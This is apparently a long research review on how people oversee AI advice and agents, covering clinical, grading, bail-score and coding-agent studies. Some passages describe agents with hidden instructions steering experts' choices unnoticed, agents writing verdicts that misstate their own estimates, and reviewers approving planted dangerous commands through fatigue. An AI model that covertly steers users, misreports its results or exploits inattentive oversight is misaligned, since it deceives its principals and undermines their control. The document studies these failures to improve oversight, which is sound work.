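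In the model, people who only underweight the AI still benefit from seeing its predictions, but less than they could. People who double count can do worse than they would alone. The radiologists did both, and the researchers calculated that it would be best to give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, a form of deferral in which radiologists would seldom see the AI's advice.

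Fact-checkers also underused AI, but for a different reason. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking statements online responded too little to the AI's predictions and made less effort when it was confident. Moehring describes this experiment and the one on radiologists in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, an interview by Krass (2025). The fact-checkers mainly overrated their own information, and sometimes overrode the AI when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. The radiologists valued their own information roughly correctly but underrated the AI's. A course on the limits of people's own judgement might therefore help fact-checkers more than radiologists. Moehring also suggests training AI to concentrate on evidence that people don't already use, which would reduce double counting.

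*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### The source and direction of advice

People may follow a wrong suggestion because it comes from a machine or because it is the first answer they see. To separate these explanations in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI system had. The mark was either harsh, for an exercise that deserved 8, or lenient, for one that deserved 2. A list showed which of the student's answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark before giving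 their own.

When the mark was too harsh and was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark. Attributing the harsh mark to AI instead increased this distance by 0.3 points (22%) in the main statistical estimate, although the plain averages differ by only 0.2 points (14%). When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference.

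A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair one. So even with a colleague's mark, the teachers on average removed only about half of an error they could see. The effect of the first mark was much stronger than the additional effect of the AI label.

Teachers generally thought less of the AI than of the colleague. Those who considered it competent were more likely to leave its harsh mark in place, and Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to how competent and responsible the AI seemed. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to correct it. An employer might choose people like these to supervise its hiring software. If they behaved like the teachers, they would correct an applicant's score more readily when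 it was too high than when it was too low. However, the experiment gave each teacher only one made-up exercise, and nobody's grade depended on it.

AI advice also made people stricter in a real competition. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the first round of a 2024 health challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 proposals should advance. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and others also saw its reasons. People with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who worked alone.

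This experiment is unusually close to the hiring example, because people were filtering proposals and the ones they failed didn't reach the next judges. Nobody knows which proposals deserved to pass, so the additional rejections might have been right or wrong. The increase in rejections also depends on how often GPT-4 recommended failure, so it doesn't show that AI advice always makes people stricter.

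When judging criteria that were matters of opinion, people followed GPT-4's recommendations 12 percentage points more often if they saw its written reasons. The reasons made little difference on matters of fact. Lane and colleagues found the same pattern among experts and non-experts. People who clicked around more when GPT-4 recommended failure on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it. They may have already been sceptical and looked for evidence to support their view.

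### Judging before seeing the advice

One common remedy for anchoring is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem for themselves. Other forms show advice only on request or after a delay. In earlier experiments, these measures reduced reliance on AI and improved results, but took more time.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other recorded its own answers first, then saw the predictions and could revise those answers.

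Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's predictions agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers afterward, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They also found it less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its predictions from the start gained slightly in accuracy, but they lost most of the potential benefit by accepting its errors. For life-threatening findings, the order made little difference. Answering first didn't take longer overall.

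Answering first therefore protected people from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to advice in general. That could be useful with a poor machine and harmful with a good one. An organisation deciding whether people should answer before seeing the advice would need to know how good its machine is, which can change.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI got worse without warning. The 48 participants classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were medical students in their final year. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the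 on-screen picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording, as an additional sign of a fault.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI's was wrong for all of the last ten, participants rejected its answer 58% of the time in those recordings. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. In the last ten, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first protects people from a failing machine.

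The people who judged before seeing the AI's advice had reasonable opinions and then gave them up. Their first answers didn't become significantly less accurate during the experiment, but their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Only six participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

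In the first ten recordings, by contrast, the AI performed well and the participants relied on it too little. They overturned some of its correct answers and did worse than the AI alone. The same participants relied on it too much when it performed badly.

The veterinary radiologists probably kept their first answers more often because they were specialists doing their usual work. Nearly half of the participants in the heart trial had no professional experience, and listening to heart recordings was new to most of them. The trial also made the AI fail faster and more completely than most real systems do. Participants worked through the blocks in a fixed order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

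### A second person instead of advice

A person who has formed an opinion still has to decide what to do if the machine disagrees. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a workflow that gives this decision to someone else. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

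If each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

*p·a* + *p*²·(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)·*a·p*.

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person has to choose the correct answer. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the final decision is right 82.6% of the time.

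The researchers compared this workflow with ordinary AI advice, using ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and classifying reviews. They combined people's unaided answers with the AI's to calculate how accurate the workflow would have been. It would have been more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

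The difference came from how people resolved disagreements with the AI. People receiving advice mostly kept their first answers, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was right and they had first disagreed, they changed their answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who hadn't committed to an answer sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, people receiving advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The workflow with a second person did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

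The advantage comes partly from extra labour. Depending on the task, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, while the ordinary method used one. Berger and colleagues note that a hospital could use its most experienced staff for these cases. The workflow also needs people with some skill at the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

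The workflow doesn't protect against a machine that fails completely. If *a* falls to zero in the example, the final answer is right 49% of the time, compared with 70% for one person working alone. But the organisation would have a record of independent answers, and disagreements between person and AI would jump from 38% of cases to 70%. With ordinary advice, people who follow the failing machine hide part of that change. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers should monitor systems for faults, because a doctor sees one patient at a time.

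An employer that used the workflow for its first selection would need somebody to read all 500 applications without software. Using it for the manager's choice among 10 would take much less work.

### Explanations as a remedy

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people tell good machine advice from bad. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and earned money for correct ones. Explanations increased accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations from an AI that is right 80% of the time would improve average accuracy by about 2.5 points. That improvement would come from persuading people more often, so it gives little reason to expect them to catch the AI's errors.

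The form of the explanation also affects accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. One group had no help, and the other three each received a different kind of output from GPT-4. Those who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. A diagnosis without reasoning, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, brought no clear improvement.

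When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of five gave that same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with around 30% or lower for those who saw step-by-step reasoning or a single diagnosis. The list's failure is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Seeing several options didn't make the radiologists compare them carefully.

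Step-by-step reasoning may have done well partly because GPT-4's diagnoses were more accurate in that format. They were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. It still had an advantage in an analysis of all cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. Radiologists followed the advice about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was right, so they probably weren't checking the explanation step by step.

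### Laboratory error rates and ordinary work

An experiment has to show people many machine errors in a short time, so its error rate is higher than a useful machine's. In ordinary work, the share of bad decisions depends on both how often the machine is wrong and how often people accept its errors. If a machine is wrong in 30% of cases and people accept half of its errors, 15% of decisions go wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of cases and people accept 80% of its errors, 1.6% go wrong. A hospital therefore can't use the mammogram results to predict how many patients it will misdiagnose.

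People may also behave differently when errors are rare. In a reader study reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found cancer in about 5 to 6 of every 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images will probably look harder than one who has seen 200 healthy women in a row. Someone who has used an accurate system for a year may also trust it more than a study participant who has seen ten correct suggestions.

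Other differences could make ordinary work safer. Doctors normally have the patient's history, can order another test or ask a colleague, and are responsible for what happens. In the chest X-ray experiment, the history alone improved judgement. But doctors also deal with interruptions, fatigue and long lists of patients, which a ten-second countdown doesn't reproduce. Experiments give better evidence about comparisons, such as whether judging first helps, than about absolute error rates. Even the comparisons can change with the task and the people, as the two studies of judging first suggest.

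Sánchez concludes that the strongest evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials of AI in screening, while the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weaker designs. But an hour-long experiment can't show whether people lose skill over months of using AI. In one before-and-after study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some of that fall.

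## Experiments and usage records on cases prepared by AI

In most of the experiments with wrong machine advice, people could check the evidence. A radiologist who doubted the AI's suggestion could look at the mammogram again. But when an AI agent cleans the data, picks a statistical method and writes up the result, the evidence a person receives already depends on the agent's choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert working with an agent still makes the decisions that matter, while the agent writes the code and does the calculations.

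### Four analytic choices and a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. The participants had to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members, then recommend extending it to all farms or closing it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes and runs programs.

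The task involved four analytic choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options for each.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences between farms, then compare their productivity | Compare how much productivity changed in each group |
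| Farms covered | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

Every option is defensible, but they can give different results. If the advisers persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, for example, yield per hectare might rise by 5% and yield per dollar by only 1%. The board would then extend the service if it used yield per hectare and close it if it used yield per dollar.

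A coin flip set which option the participant's agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, according to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytic choices, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the agent. So an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Among participants who had already taken a side, those whose agent then disagreed were 53 points more likely to switch than those whose agent agreed.

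The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Favouring one policy raised its popularity by 17 points, which could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.069). This test was also weaker, since each participant made four analytic choices but only one recommendation. Yet the coin flips on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, the agent influenced the recommendation mainly by shaping the estimate participants based it on. Similarly, a manager could reject the applicant an agent recommends but still choose someone using criteria the agent suggested.

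Participants could mostly recall what they had chosen, and over half considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An auditor who asked these analysts to explain their decisions would have heard sensible reasons but rarely learned that they came from the agent. IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

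In an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), most users found AI advisers helpful even though the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option.

### How far the result applies

The coin flips gave the agent stronger preferences than it might otherwise have had. An ordinary agent may argue less firmly for its choices, or choose differently from one session to the next. But agents can favour certain results without secret instructions. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical data labelled as being about a vaccine, alcohol or an unnamed exposure, and their results differed with the label. For one model, the vaccine results moved closer to the others when the prompt stated more clearly which effect to estimate. An employer might likewise reduce an agent's influence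 by writing down what counts as relevant experience before the agent sees any applications.

All 50 participants worked on the same kind of task for a fictional client, so the 86% may not apply to people with years of knowledge about their own organisation. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent may have persuaded participants, or they may have followed it to save time. A smaller weakness is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

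IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. An organisation could therefore get better calculations while leaving the agent to choose the assumptions behind them. If many organisations used the same agent, their analyses might also agree because the agent tends to make the same choices, and readers could mistake this for independent confirmation.

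The researchers suggest that an agent should present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first may not be enough, since many participants abandoned a side they had already taken, but it would at least leave a record when users change their minds.

### Finished reports and summaries

A reviewer who sees only the finished analysis has even less information. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that ordinary review checks whether an analysis is valid given the chosen method, but often can't reveal whether someone picked that method from many because it gave the answer they wanted. Human researchers do this too. When researchers with different views on immigration analysed the same data, opponents of immigration tended to find that it weakens support for the welfare state, and supporters tended to find the opposite. With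 agents, someone can run dozens of analyses with little effort and report only one. The reader then can't see the discarded analyses, just as the manager can't see the 490 rejected applicants.

An agent's written conclusion can also differ from its numbers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers prompted agents to favour conclusions that supported a hypothesis. One agent's estimates barely moved, but its written verdicts almost always supported the hypothesis. In one run, it wrote that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic, then used the looser rule. The verdicts alone would have misled a reader, and checking only the estimates would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

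Official work raises the same problem whenever staff read a summary in place of a file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caseworker decides asylum claims from AI summaries of long interviews. Let *e* be the share of summaries with a serious error, *o* the share of cases in which the caseworker opens the transcript, and *d* the share of errors that they find when they do. The share of cases decided on a wrong summary is

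*e* × (1 − *o*·*d*).

If 5% of summaries are wrong (*e*), and caseworkers open 20% of transcripts (*o*) and catch 80% of the errors when they do (*d*), 42 of 1,000 decisions would rest on a wrong summary. Opening every transcript would reduce this to 10, but would take up much of the time the summaries saved. An agency that publishes only the accuracy of its summaries and the minutes saved leaves out *o* and *d*, which describe the human check. Even a high *o* may be misleading if caseworkers open transcripts mainly when a summary looks odd, because they would have no reason to check a fluent summary that omits a fact.

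People who let an agent do more of the work may be worse at judging the result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more work finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. These results suggest that an employer who rewards finished work may discourage the people most able to check it. They don't prove that delegation caused the errors, because the study was small and participants chose how much to delegate.

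### The weight people give to risk

In the feature-highlighting model, the facts that software shows affect what the decider believes about a case. Showing a risk score might also change how much the decider cares about risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested this online with 2,140 members of the public. Some decided whether to release criminal defendants before trial, and others whether to grant government loans for home improvements.

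Deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial requires a factual estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss the trial and a value judgment about how much risk justifies locking up someone whom no court has convicted. Earlier experiments had mixed the two. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk score made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a wealthier one. The score might have changed the judges' estimates of risk or what they did with the same estimate.

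Green and Chen separated these effects by examining how likely people were to detain a defendant or refuse a loan at a given level of perceived risk. This table uses invented numbers to show two ways a score could change the decision even if the estimate stays the same.

| Perceived risk | Detained or refused without a score | More sensitive to risk | More cautious throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 38% |
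| 60% | 50% | 60% | 58% |

The scores made people's predictions more accurate in both settings, but also changed how they weighed risk in their decisions. In the bail setting, participants became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, they became more cautious at every level of risk, and government aid fell by 8.3%. Green and Chen conclude that these shifts counteracted the potential benefits of better predictions.

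More caution isn't always a mistake, since officials may have been lending too freely before. But a government that buys software to improve its predictions may also change its policy without anyone voting for it. Having a person make the final decision offers little protection, because they may feel they are applying the same standard as always.

The participants were not judges or loan officers, whose training and professional pride affect how they use a score. Green and Chen reply that in other experiments, judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople. They also argue for testing such tools in the laboratory first, because by the time a problem shows up in real court records, many people have already been affected.

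*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that an AI recommendation can change how much evidence people require, and therefore which kinds of errors they make. Suppose two forensic analysts each make 10 errors in 100 cases. One wrongly identifies eight innocent people and misses two suspects, while the other wrongly identifies two and misses eight. They are equally accurate, but their errors have very different consequences. An AI recommendation can move people from one pattern towards the other. Tools that help people explore different interpretations without recommending an answer left the amount of evidence they required close to what it was without AI.

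### What a 93% approval rate means

Until Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In ordinary work, users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post attributes this partly to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after approving many requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

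A high approval rate is also what one would expect from careful people supervising a good agent. If *g* is the share of requests that are sound, *a* the share of sound requests that the user approves and *b* the share of unsound ones, then

approval rate = *g*·*a* + (1 − *g*)·*b*.

Suppose 940 of 1,000 requests are sound. A careful user who approves 99% of those and none of the other 60 has an approval rate of 93%. An inattentive user who rejects 7% of requests at random has the same approval rate but lets through about 56 of the unsound requests. Similarly, a rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent had improved, that its users had grown tired, or both.

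Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so it was known which request should be blocked. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Only six of the 143 commands the testers blocked got past the classifier, so adding the human check to the automated one would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

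This is stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic published the results to support making the classifier the default in its own product. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The test included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

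Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and some may reject one because they've had a better idea, so the gap doesn't only reflect how closely they pay attention. Still, a person reviewing a plan can change the whole direction of the work, whereas each permission request concerns a single command. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats steering an agent as a separate practice from monitoring it in real time or auditing its work afterwards. Reviewing a plan lets people steer the agent, while answering permission requests is closer to monitoring it.

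### Records of what reviewers inspect

An approval log contains the user's answer but not what they looked at before giving it. Clicks, reading times and opened files can provide some of that information, as the MIT Solve judges' clicks and the Danish recruiters' CV views did.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests several warning signs to look for in such records. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or stay flat while the agent's work becomes more complex. Disagreement may decline over a long session. A reviewer may stop asking for more information even when the stakes rise. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer becoming faster with practice, and a record that someone opened a document doesn't show that they understood it. Planted errors are a clearer test because the organisation knows what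 the reviewer should have found.

There is little research on how people supervise agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or on theory. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time, but developers who take them inspect the agent's description of its work more closely than the work itself.

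### How agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems come from design, not just from careless users. Users of an agent have to do their own work while judging whether each step is safe, accurate and appropriate. The agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. It interrupts when it needs permission, which may be when the user can't think about the question. People under this load rely on quick impressions, and a fluent explanation makes a good one even if it is wrong.

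The problem grows over time. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less its operators practice, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skill needed to check the agent's work.

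Companies may make this worse by training agents on human approval. If a tired user approves a plan because it is short and confident, and the company counts that approval as success, training will favour short, confident plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. Hiring software that learned from how quickly managers accepted its shortlists could similarly learn to supply familiar-looking candidates and smooth summaries. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed product.

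They propose six kinds of remedy, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents.

| Remedy | What it involves | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | People record their own view first, answer a probing question or compare alternatives before a serious step | The manager writes down what the job needs before seeing the shortlist |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about important actions and presents related ones together; software checks the rest | The agent asks about the rejection rule once, not about 490 rejections |
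| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks review times and disagreement, plants known errors and audits past decisions | A strong applicant is deliberately left off a test shortlist |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI and learn what errors to expect | Recruiters read the applications for one vacancy a month unaided |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Nobody reviews shortlists all day |
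| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, don't profit from approving and face no target for volume | The person who audits rejections has no hiring quota to meet |

The evidence for these remedies varies. Recording their own view first made the veterinary radiologists less responsive to both good and bad advice, and this remedy didn't help in the heart-sound trial. The testers' performance declined over long sessions, which suggests that breaks might help, but that study didn't test them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance. Staff who know that their employer measures reading time can leave a file open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, because rotation and audits still work when reviewers are too tired to notice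 their own fatigue.

They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in time. The second is that better explanations and logs would help. They agree, but doubt that tired or underqualified reviewers could make good use of them. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on future advances, and that training on the approval of inattentive people could move systems in the wrong direction.

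The reply to the first objection relies on early evidence, including users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. It is still uncertain how much skill people lose by supervising agents for years. But the planted commands revealed a decline within a single session, which gives organisations a reason to act before the long-term effect is known.

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a classifier make most permission decisions. This partly matches the view of Mitchell and colleagues, who also want automated checks to save human attention for decisions that need judgement. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it has no comparable rule for an agent that compares farms by yield per hectare when yield per dollar would have reversed the recommendation.

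## Field studies of risk scores given to judges and child-welfare staff

A judge who receives a risk score at a bail hearing can still read the police report, and a hotline worker who receives one has already heard the caller. Because the software adds a score without removing any information, courts and child-protection agencies provide a fairly direct test of the final human decision in cases that affect real people.

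### The Dane County trial

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores for judges in criminal cases. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the hearing that follows an arrest. At this hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) and cash bail (money the arrested person must deposit before release).

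The software, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history but not their race or gender. It rates from 1 to 6 the risk that the person will miss a court date and, separately, the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local rules and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail.

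A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only in even-numbered cases. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details, such as whether the person had a job or family nearby. The risk scores used none of this information.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the trial. The 2024 version of their paper shows how often the judge and the software agreed.

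| Judge's decision | Software's recommendation | Cases without the printout | Cases with the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the printout and 24% with it, so the advice had some influence.

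### Selective labels step by step

To find out whether the advice made the judge more accurate, researchers have to count two kinds of error. The first, which they can observe, occurs when the judge grants a signature bond and the person commits a new crime. The second occurs when the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, nobody can observe this second error directly, since the person never received a signature bond.

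Random assignment offers a way around part of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 100 cases.

| Result | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 55 | 57 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 20 | 18 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 25 |

Some of the 25 people with cash bail in each group would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, but nobody knows how many. However, people were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same total number, *N*, of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. The judge then imposed unnecessary bail on *N* − 55 people in the group without the score and *N* − 57 in the group with it.

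Those numbers are 5 and 3 if *N* is 60, and 20 and 18 if *N* is 75. Either way, with the score, two fewer people face unnecessary bail and two fewer people who go on to commit a crime get signature bonds, for a total of four fewer errors per 100 cases. Researchers can therefore measure the change in errors without knowing how many errors the judge made in either group.

This works only if the score affects the arrested person solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told a man that his score showed a high risk of missing court, for example, he might make a point of turning up.

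The real numbers changed very little. In Imai and colleagues' published counts, 22.4% of cases without the printout ended in a signature bond and a new crime, compared with 21.3% with it. The share that ended in a signature bond and no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. Total errors, counted by the method above, fell by about 1.7 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy.

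### What the software would have done alone

The software never decided a case in the trial, but the disagreements in the first table limit how well it could have done. When the judge did not have the printout, he or she granted signature bonds to 195 people for whom the software recommended cash bail, and their behaviour is known. Suppose 140 of them committed no new crime. Following the software's recommendations would then have meant unnecessary bail for those 140 people.

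The judge also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the software recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how they would have behaved on one, but even if all 89 decisions were unnecessary, the software would have made at least 51 more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge.

Using a more precise version of this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the software alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge. The result for all errors together is less clear and depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. When the outcome was any new crime, the judge was clearly better only if one unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.78 times as much as one missed crime. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, and the software was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

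They also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the facts that the risk score uses, and it too was harsher than the judge. Much stronger models now exist, and Llama 3 didn't have the police officer's account, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the full trial. The printout moved court officials' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when officials had the printout and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The printout also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

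Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the scores distinguished poorly between people. Those with a high risk score for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with a low one. Second, bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even perfect advice about bail could have prevented little crime.

The second reason also complicates the measure of accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if they would also have committed one on cash bail, so a judge could do well on this measure and still prevent hardly any crime.

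### Judging a tool by what it changes

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that when a person makes the decision, organisations should evaluate a risk score as a policy, by comparing what happens to people with and without it. Vendors usually compare the score's predictions with what happened. Raji and Liu consider this the wrong test because accurate predictions may not change decisions, or may change them for the worse.

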